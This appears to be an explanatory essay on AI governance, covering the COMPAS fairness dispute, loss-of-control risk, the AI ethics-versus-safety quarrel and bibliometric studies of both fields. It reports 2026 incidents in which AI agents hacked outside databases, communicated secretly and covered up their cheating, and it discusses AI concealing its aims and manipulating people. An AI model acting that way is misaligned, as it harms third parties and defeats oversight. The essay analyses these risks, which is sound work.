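# How AI governance weighs bias and fairness against catastrophic risk

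## What are the two sets of concerns?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Two sets of concerns shape it. One is about present harms, which AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, and decisions that nobody can explain or answer for. The other is about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. Governments, researchers and companies disagree about how much attention each set deserves.

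### Algorithmic bias and the COMPAS case

Algorithmic bias occurs when an AI system systematically treats some groups of people worse than others. A system can be biased and still perform well on average. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that raises a lender's overall profit while refusing creditworthy minority applicants. The model learned from past lending records, which reflect redlining, the old practice among American lenders of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

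The most widely discussed real case comes from the criminal courts. Judges in many parts of the United States consult software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, chiefly when they decide on bail and sometimes when they pass sentence. One such program, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), came from the company Northpointe and rates each defendant from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published a test of it. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, kept those from the pretrial stage, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked up whom the police had arrested again within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. For 7,214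 defendants they had a full two years of records, with these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those flagged as higher risk | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been labeled higher-risk. White defendants who were arrested again were more likely than comparable Black defendants to have been labeled lower-risk. Northpointe answered that its test was unbiased because it predicted equally well for both groups. The last row of the table roughly supports this, since a higher-risk label meant about a 60% chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica accepted that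 figure in its reply but stood by its criticism of the errors.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists assembled their two-year sample, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake does not settle the dispute in either side's favor. It changes the precision figures but barely changes the two error rates, which were central to ProPublica's complaint.

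### Why fairness needs a choice of metric

ProPublica and Northpointe used different fairness metrics. A fairness metric is a formula for judging whether a system treats groups equally, for example by comparing their error rates. ProPublica compared the false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags) and the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders whom it misses). Northpointe defended the tool using precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend.

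Even a very good tool generally cannot satisfy both, and an invented example shows why. Groups A and B have 100 people each; 50 people in A and 20 in B will reoffend. In each group, the tool has 80% precision and catches 80% of the reoffenders, a measure known as recall.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags | 40 | 16 |
| People whom the tool flags wrongly | 10 | 4 |
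| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The tool has the same precision and recall for both groups, but a harmless member of A is four times as likely to be falsely flagged as a harmless member of B. This is because A has a higher base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The tool therefore flags more people in A. One flag in five is wrong in both groups, so A also has more false flags, and they are spread over fewer harmless people.

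The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova put this into one equation. In the notation of Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, p is the base rate, PPV the precision, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula restates the counting. The tool correctly flags a share (1 − FNR) of the reoffenders. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or 0.25 at 80% precision. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate. For group A, the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%; for group B, it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If p differs between two groups and precision is the same, at least one of the error rates must differ too.

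An official could still make the false alarm rates match by flagging twelve more harmless people in B, which would raise B's rate to 20%. Nobody in A would be better off, and a flag in B would be right only half the time, compared with four times in five in A. A judge would then have reason to treat two people with the same label differently.

The same conflict arises with tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions. The first, calibration, requires scores to mean the same thing in each group, so that among people with a score of 70%, about 70% reoffend. The second requires people who will reoffend to get the same average score in each group, and the third requires the same for people who will not. The paper proves that all three can hold together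 only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those situations. The proof is not specific to software, so it also applies to a panel of human judges estimating risks.

Later work has made the result more precise without overturning it. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with one of degree, and works out how much unfairness of each kind a scoring system must have. That is closer to the choice an agency faces, since a gap of two percentage points is less serious than a gap of twenty.

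The choice of metric therefore depends on what happens after someone is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where every false positive is someone detained who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to all patients needs calibrated scores above all. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes a philosophical case against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all, even for detention. Chouldechova, who calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", points out that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help, in which case a high score is closer to a benefit than a penalty.

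All of this assumes the base rates are right, and they may not be. Everyone in the COMPAS dispute counted arrests, because nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, reanalysed the COMPAS data with methods meant to separate the effect of race from the effects of factors correlated with it. They found racial bias in the data, and more of it in the output of common models trained on those data. A standard objection to fairness rules is that equalising errors makes predictions less accurate and so releases more people who will commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that accuracy shouldn't be measured against a skewed record of arrests. If the police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. This seems right as far as it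 goes, but without a record of true offending, neither side can say how much of the gap policing explains.

### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risks vary widely in scale. The most extreme is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed tens of millions of people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity could recover from it. Concerns about AI on this scale mostly involve its misuse for weapons, loss of control over it, and a gradual loss of human influence.

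In the case of misuse, the AI system does what its user wants, and the user wants a weapon. Biological weapons get the most attention. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they had tested the models beforehand and could not rule out that these would give novices meaningful help towards such weapons. Being unable to rule out such help is weaker than having evidence that novices can succeed with it.

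Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The mathematician Olle Häggström lays out the usual argument for expecting it. According to Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, it needs three premises:

1. It is possible to build a machine far better than any human at the mental tasks that matter for taking power.
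2. Developers could do so in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless they take great care over the machine's goals, it may end up with goals that conflict with human welfare.

A mismatch of goals could become dangerous because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, acquires resources and conceals its intentions while it is still weak. Such a system could resist its operators without hating anyone.

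Each premise has critics. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have objected to the third, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people is wrong. Häggström replies that a machine could understand human morality and still not share it. He grants that the theory is not as certain as a theorem. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. In its summary of the 2026 safety report, ASIS, an association of security professionals, says that some call it implausible and others think it likely enough to matter.

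Part of the difficulty is that "loss of control" covers events of very different severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions, found no consensus that policymakers could act on, and proposed a scale. "Deviation" causes some harm but people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, up to human extinction. People who call loss of control far-fetched and people who say it has already happened may be talking about opposite ends of that scale.

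Humans can lose influence gradually, without an attacker or a rebellious machine, as people and institutions hand work and decisions to AI systems one step at a time. Each step looks sensible, but eventually human choices have little effect on the economy or the state. Bengio and colleagues discuss a related worry, risks to human autonomy, under the heading of "systemic risks", a term the European Union's AI Act defines differently.

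Policymakers have limited evidence about most of these scenarios, whereas regulators of courtroom software can count its past mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to severe harm.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Writers on AI policy often call present harms "near-term" and catastrophic risk "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) examined how researchers used these terms and found that they mixed four distinctions: capabilities (whether the problem comes from today's AI systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (whether the effects fall on society now or far in the future), certainty (how well researchers understand the problem and how speculative it is), and extremity (how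 large the harm could be). Each is a matter of degree, and an issue can rank low on one and high on another.

Three of the risks above show how poorly the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cover four dimensions. A biased risk score comes from simple statistical software already in use. Its effects begin at once, its existence is well documented, and its harm, though grave for the person jailed, is far smaller than mass death. Loss of control to a machine more capable than humans is at the opposite end of all four dimensions. It would require much more advanced systems, its effects could be permanent, the case for it is largely theoretical, and the worst outcome is extinction. The labels fit these two risks, but they don't fit AI help with a biological weapon. That help could come from models not much more advanced than those on the market, and the deaths could follow soon after. The evidence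 is suggestive and incomplete, and the potential harm is enormous. This risk is near-term by capability and impact, and "long-term" only in the sense that it is extreme.

Using one word for both capabilities and impacts also hides questions about the distant effects of current systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how products that rely on large amounts of data are changing what people expect of privacy. These questions don't fit under "near-term", even though they don't involve a superhuman machine.

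The labels have also led people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, using it to rebut the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never depended on when such AI would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom as one over how important and tractable the problem was at the time.

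Since then, many forecasts have shortened. Häggström recalls that a leading 2020 forecast put the median arrival of transformative AI about three decades away, and that by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. He proposes dropping the term "long-term" because it makes little sense for an event that many leading experts think could happen within the decade. Those forecasts could be wrong. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically. Even so, catastrophic risk could be near enough to worry people who aren't concerned about the distant future.

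In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) observe that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and that calling them "near-term" concerns can belittle the people who work on them by implying that they are short-sighted. The label "long-term", by contrast, makes its users sound farsighted.

### AI ethics and AI safety

Two research and advocacy traditions have developed around these concerns. AI ethics focuses on present harms, justice and accountability. Bristow and colleagues trace it to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. AI safety focuses on keeping highly capable systems under control and preventing catastrophe. Its older roots are in control theory problems of the mid-twentieth century, and many of its present members belong to a community that formed around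 existential risk. The two traditions often appeared as rival camps in the public disputes that followed the 2023 open letters on AI risk.

These names are also misleading. Concern for the survival of future generations is an ethical position, and a wrongful arrest based on a biased program's advice is a safety matter for the person arrested. Institutions draw the line in different places, and the same institution may move it from one year to the next. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

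Many people belong to both traditions or to neither. Häggström says he has tried to work in both, though he cares mostly about safety. Bristow and colleagues identify many more than two positions, because people who agree about extinction may disagree about open-source models or the power of large companies. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own research in an area that the usual division leaves out, the medium- to long-term effects of systems that exist now or soon will. Six years later, Prunkl was one of the two lead writers of the 2026 safety report.

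## How did the dispute begin, and who holds which position?

The public quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety began with a dispute inside Google. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, left after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's chatbots. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google fired her for refusing to withdraw the paper, but Google said she had resigned. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition calling her treatment "unprecedented research censorship".

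Gebru had written the paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, with her Google colleague Margaret Mitchell and the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. The title likens a language model to a parrot, which can reproduce speech without understanding it. At this stage the dispute was between researchers and their employer, and it did not concern extinction. AI safety became part of the dispute more than two years later, through a list of references.

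### The open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The institute is a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) lists early signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. The number of signatures later passed 31,000. Some early signatures were fake, including one in the name of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the institute began to verify each new name, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling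 for a pause on AI development*.

The letter does touch on present harms. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over all the jobs, and they wanted watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm. The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the body, but the letter cites the Stochastic Parrots paper, among other research, for its claim that AI poses "profound risks to society and humanity."

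Its four authors replied within days on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They agreed with the letter about watermarks, which they had proposed in 2021, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed its sensible recommendations. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted a law that makes companies disclose their training data and model designs, and a say for the people AI systems affect most, such as migrants at automated borders and the workers who filter disturbing output. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

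Saying "none" was too strong. The signatories had raised concerns about synthetic media and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But they did not mention exploited workers or stolen data, and the complaint about discrimination was accurate.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI systems, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. A CNN interviewer asked why he had not spoken up in 2020, when Gebru lost her job. He answered that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as the prospect of machines more intelligent than people taking over. Mitchell, quoted in Fortune (2023), called it a privilege to jump past the discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography that were already hurting people. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and also a former Google employee, told Fast Company that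 the first people to raise concrete concerns had generally been women, particularly women of colour. She summed up the reception of Hinton's warning as "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true".

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the shortest and best known of the letters. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and grouped that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading developers (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), and noted that no leader of Meta had signed.

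The sentence mentions no present harm, but the accompanying material does. A preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) described as more than twice as long as the statement, acknowledged a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" and said the most severe were hard to raise in public. The press release added that the harms people already felt needed attention too. Few readers who saw the sentence in a headline will have seen either document.

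Some of the criticism came from within the AI safety field. Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, philosophers who were then fellows at the Center for AI Safety, wrote in The Boston Globe that they took the risks from future systems seriously, but that people should avoid rhetoric like Hinton's answer on CNN. They argued that playing down present harms benefits only the companies.

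Some researchers still ranked extinction above other dangers from AI. When an interviewer asked Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter." That August, Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he thought the possibility that machines would replace humanity was a more serious danger than discrimination, though he added that present bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". That addition also became a subject of dispute.

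The Future of Life Institute's later letters varied in how much attention they gave to present harms. In October 2023 the institute and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, proposed three American policies to address both current and future harms. In late 2025 the institute demanded a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely. By the institute's count, that statement has 134,015 signatures. Its central demand names no particular harm, present or future. The institute's declaration of March 2026 warned against replacing people in ever more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", concerns close to those the Stochastic Parrots authors had accused it of ignoring three years earlier.

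By the summer of 2026 the slogan was "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most capable AI systems, and an open letter that July used the phrase in its title. Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, a magazine sympathetic to technological progress, describe two reactions to AI developers' own alarm about the technology. Some people took it as proof that the danger was serious. Others suspected that the companies were looking for a way to spend less on a race none of them could win.

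### Five positions

In 2023, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* divided the participants into doomsayers, reformers and "warriors", who think in terms of national security and competition with China. This division leaves out people who want to treat both kinds of risk together, and people who doubt the catastrophic risk but belong to none of the three factions. Five positions describe the participants more fully, though many people hold parts of several.

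Gebru, Bender and the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, put present harms first. Their best argument is that companies can be held responsible for these harms. A law could forbid a company from training a model on artists' work without permission, or from selling one that discriminates, and the victims can testify. Talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts attention from the company to its product. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's managing director, adds in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* that these harms fall unevenly and deepen existing inequality, so it matters whose needs get priority.

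In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro take this further and ask who decides what counts as a catastrophe. Racism against Black people was used to justify slavery and colonialism, which were catastrophes in any ordinary sense, yet AI safety researchers classify racial harm as "bias". Häggström complains that AI ethicists rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for existential risk. That complaint applies to those who call the risk a fantasy, but not to the argument from responsibility, which would hold even if the risk were real.

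Hinton and the Center for AI Safety represent the view that catastrophic risk should come first. Hinton told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", but also that the existential risk was "close enough that we ought to be working very hard right now", as Fortune (2023) reported. He admitted that he had no solution and was not sure one existed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, notes that the public gave little thought to pandemics before Covid-19, and argues that by the time a danger is obvious it is late to start building institutions against it. Both arguments rest on the idea that people can appeal against a biased decision and correct the program, but nobody would be left to correct an extinction. Hendrycks has also said that societies can manage several risks at once, so putting catastrophic risk first is closer to Hinton's and Tegmark's remarks than to the center's stated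 policy.

Others take both concerns seriously. Bengio signed both letters of spring 2023, and the 2025 edition of the international safety report he leads covered bias and privacy as well as catastrophe. Häggström argues for an alliance between the two sides, drawing on the blogger Scott Alexander. Within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, users had learned to get around its safeguards against both drug recipes and racist slurs. Alexander concluded that people who want less racist AI and people who fear that AI will kill them have the same problem, because the leading companies do not know how to control what they build. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also see one problem, but they blame competition for pushing companies to release products before they are safe or fair.

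One diagnosis calls for research on control and the other for rules for companies, but neither covers every problem. COMPAS was simple software that its maker fully controlled, and people still could not agree on what a fair score would be.

AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, offers a more guarded version. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously and could imagine the two kinds of work informing each other. But they think cooperation fails as soon as one side puts existential risk in a higher category than everything else. They also describe a path from present harms to catastrophe, in which rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and societies that cannot coordinate cannot deal with existential threats. They consider this path about as plausible as one through misaligned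 AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want, but they offer no measurement to support that judgment.

In a 2026 book chapter, Häggström attributes the conflict mostly to misunderstanding. He had expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that these calls came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp. This may be weaker evidence of tolerance than he thinks. A camp with generous funders has less reason to complain about attention, and Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had directed to AI safety research. People can also dismiss other concerns without asking anyone to stop voicing them, as Tegmark's remark did.

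Sceptics about catastrophe dispute the scenario itself. Four researchers, one of them a vice president at Google, made the most detailed case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, then ask how it could drive humans extinct. One species has usually driven another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or altering its environment. They argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a system that killed its suppliers would also destroy itself. That would change only if mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation all ran without human labour, and each step towards such an economy would be visible years ahead. Handing weapons of mass destruction to autonomous systems would also be a visible step, and it would be reckless however intelligent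 the systems were. Richards and colleagues call these steps "checkpoints" at which people could reconsider. They accept continued research on extinction and object only to making it a global priority.

The weak point is manipulation. Hinton responds to the claim that software has no hands by saying that AI systems "can certainly get us to pull levers", and Häggström similarly argues that a machine that can deceive people doesn't need robots. Richards and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and recommend working on the scams and falsehoods AI already produces. That would help, but the checkpoints protect people only if they notice them. A system that hid its abilities until it was strong, as in the standard argument for loss of control, might pass several checkpoints before anyone looked.

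Two sceptics writing in the Breakthrough Journal concede more. They accept that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, but they object to using extinction as the test. They cite a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ruled out human extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. A standard that excludes such an event is of little use to a government. They also call the idea of misalignment incoherent, because researchers apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. But the term seems to be loosely defined rather than meaningless. The first case is misuse and the second is a step towards loss of control, and a regulator can name and address each separately.

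The fifth position is opposition to most regulation, which Häggström calls AI accelerationism and associates with the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI scientist Yann LeCun. Their best argument is that if AI can speed up medicine and make people richer, each year of delay leaves some people to die or live worse than they otherwise would, even though nobody can identify them. The Schneier essay adds, without endorsing the position, that rules that are expensive to follow can protect the large companies that ask for them from smaller rivals. In the United States, the position has had President Donald Trump's support. Hinton said on CNN that the technology lobby wanted no regulations and seemed to have persuaded Trump, and he called Trump's attempt to prevent them "crazy", according to The Daily Beast.

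Alliances among the five change with the question. In a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI poses an existential threat, LeCun argued alongside Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, against Bengio and Tegmark. LeCun would have disagreed with most AI ethicists on whether to regulate companies. Häggström wants ethics and safety to unite against the accelerationists, but Gebru has argued that safety and accelerationism belong together.

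### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru made that argument in 2024 with the philosopher Émile Torres, in a paper called *The TESCREAL bundle*. The acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism (using technology to improve human beings), extropianism (an optimistic early branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of runaway machine intelligence), cosmism (humanity's spread into space), rationalism (an online community devoted to thinking more clearly), effective altruism (doing the most good that evidence and calculation allow) and longtermism (giving great weight to the far future). According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the two coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on modern eugenics.

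As Silva retells it, the thesis traces the seven movements to the first eugenicists, who ranked people by intelligence and wanted to breed better ones. The movements inherited the eugenicists' idea of intelligence, and they continue the project by wanting to build a mind superior to any human one. The paper also argues that a technology able to create paradise could destroy humanity, and that believers take this danger as a reason to build it before someone less careful does. It adds that the movements consider humanity as a whole, so they never count a harm to one group, such as Black people, as existential. Torres concludes that safety researchers who now ask for a slowdown will rejoin the race once they believe they can control the machine, and that nobody should trust them as allies.

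Häggström rejects the thesis but concedes some of its sociological claims. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and kept racing. He recalls that until about 2022, people in AI safety hardly dared to propose slowing down, for fear of looking like enemies of technology. These points support the claim about motive better than the one about ancestry, since a company can race for money or prestige without any theory of intelligence.

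He also accuses Gebru and Torres of deceptive quotation. They left out the last fourteen words of Hinton's *Rolling Stone* remark, in which he said that people must confront bias and discrimination urgently. Silva's paper shortens the sentence in the same way. The cut suggests that Hinton thought discrimination unworthy of attention, which the full quotation contradicts. He did rank bias lower, so the criticism of his ranking still applies.

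The larger difficulty is that the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Whether people could lose control of a highly capable system depends on how such systems behave and how well people can contain them, not on who first raised the question. Judging ideas by their origin would also hurt AI ethics. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial bias in algorithms, and nobody thinks this discredits their findings. The same point applies to Häggström's suggestion, which he labels as speculation, that some AI ethicists dismiss existential risk because their politics leads them to see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. Even if he is right about their psychology, they could be right about the risk.

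A history of ideas can still be useful. It can show why a field studies some dangers and overlooks others, and it gives outsiders a reason to check the field's assumptions, above all the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could have more of. But the history can't replace that checking. Richards and colleagues question the assumption about intelligence without mentioning eugenics, and Silva's question about who defines catastrophe doesn't depend on where the ideas came from either. The history also fits some of the people involved poorly. The signatories of the extinction statement included professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and a professional interest in disasters explains why they signed at least as well as descent from transhumanism does.

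### How the incidents of 2026 changed the argument

In 2023 the Stochastic Parrots authors called loss of control hypothetical. That position became harder to defend in 2026, when AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke without authorisation into computer systems outside the companies that were developing and testing them. The most discussed case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Breakthrough Journal, the agents used message boards to communicate in secret, violated their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating.

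The same writers deny that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded the agents for undetected cheating, which taught them to cheat and to hide it. The developer then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. The writers say that every prominent incident happened while a developer was testing a model's limits, as test pilots do with prototype aircraft. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards.

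Most of this explanation is compatible with what AI safety researchers had warned about. Their argument did not depend on a system having volition, only on it pursuing a goal by means its makers did not intend and hiding those means when that helped it. Training that rewards undetected cheating is one way to produce such a system. The comparison with test flights is also imperfect, because test pilots fly where a crash should hurt nobody else, and this experiment involved Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

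The sceptics have a stronger case about how serious the events were. People found out, and the agents did not keep control of anything. These events belong near the bottom of the scale that runs from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, and they provide little evidence about whether a permanent loss is likely. They also do not settle the argument over checkpoints. A warning came well before any disaster, as Richards and colleagues said it would, but it came from systems that had learned to hide what they were doing.

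The incidents also fit poorly into a dispute between present and future harms. A company's software broke into someone else's computers, which is a present harm with an identifiable victim and builder. The principle in the 2023 Stochastic Parrots reply, that builders, not their artifacts, are accountable, applies here unchanged.

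## How separate are the two research communities?

The public quarrel of 2023 involved a few well-known people, and most researchers may not have taken part. Three studies have since counted published papers to see how far apart AI ethics and AI safety are. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined who writes papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined whether papers in one field discuss the other. Silva and Oduro tested their argument about whose harm counts as catastrophe by measuring what each field studies and how often it mentions race.

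| | Roytburg and Miller | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 6,442 on safety or ethics | 3,555 on safety or ethics | 69,290 on any AI topic, including 6,408 on safety or ethics |
| Where they come from | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Two ethics conferences since 2018; an existing collection of safety papers, plus work from 35 laboratories and researchers | 10 conferences, 2020–2025 |
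| Basis for sorting them | Keywords, then a language model | A language model reading full texts | A language model reading titles and abstracts |
| Is robustness research "safety"? | Yes | Yes | Only for language models and AI agents |

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its input is unusual or hostile. How separate the two research communities appear depends heavily on whether robustness counts as safety.

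### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and had a language model discard papers mainly about something else. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the remaining papers, linking any two people who had co-written one.

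In the network, 83.1% of links joined two people in the same field. This share measures homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% went to another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the fields lowers each field's percentage but counts only once in the total. The three percentages fit a network in which, out of every 213 links, 100 join two safety researchers, 77 join two ethics researchers and 36 join one of each. Random pairing would have kept about half of the links within a field, so 83.1% looks like strong separation.

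Part of that separation results from how Roytburg and Miller labelled researchers. They called a paper "pure" if it matched terms from only one list and "mixed" if it matched both, and they labelled each author likewise, based on all of that author's papers. Under this rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because the joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between people who work exclusively in one field, but the links between the fields must involve mixed authors, whom they apparently assigned to one side or the other.

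Co-authors will also tend to get the same label simply because they share a paper. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by keeping the network fixed and shuffling the labels at random 1,000 times. Homophily was much lower in the shuffled networks, which rules out chance, but shuffling also breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they share. The real network would therefore show more homophily than the shuffled ones even if researchers ignored field when choosing co-authors.

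Their own count of authors shows less division. Of the 4,564 people in the network, 51% have published in both fields, 27% only in safety and 22% only in ethics. Only 9.5% of papers cover both fields, and many of these people probably wrote separate papers for each. The 51% overstates the overlap, though, because it includes anyone with, for example, nine papers on reward hacking and one that mentions hate speech, and few people would say that this person works in AI ethics.

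Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, meaning the routes that link two people through the fewest co-authors. With the field labels shuffled, the figure is 86.4%, so the divide between the fields adds less than two percentage points. A few prolific people connect most of the network regardless of what its members study. The most quoted version of the finding is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the fields. Roytburg and Miller kept that wording in the version published in July 2026, but the results they report are for authors.

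Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields extremely fragile. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1% of those remaining no longer lay on any of the paths between the fields. The same thing happened when they repeated the removal with shuffled labels.

Their measure of distance is better evidence of a gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The difference is real but not large. Ethics researchers are slightly less connected to each other (15.0%) than to safety researchers, while safety researchers are the most connected to each other (23.6%). By seven steps, the difference between cross-field and same-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

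### Whether papers discuss the other field

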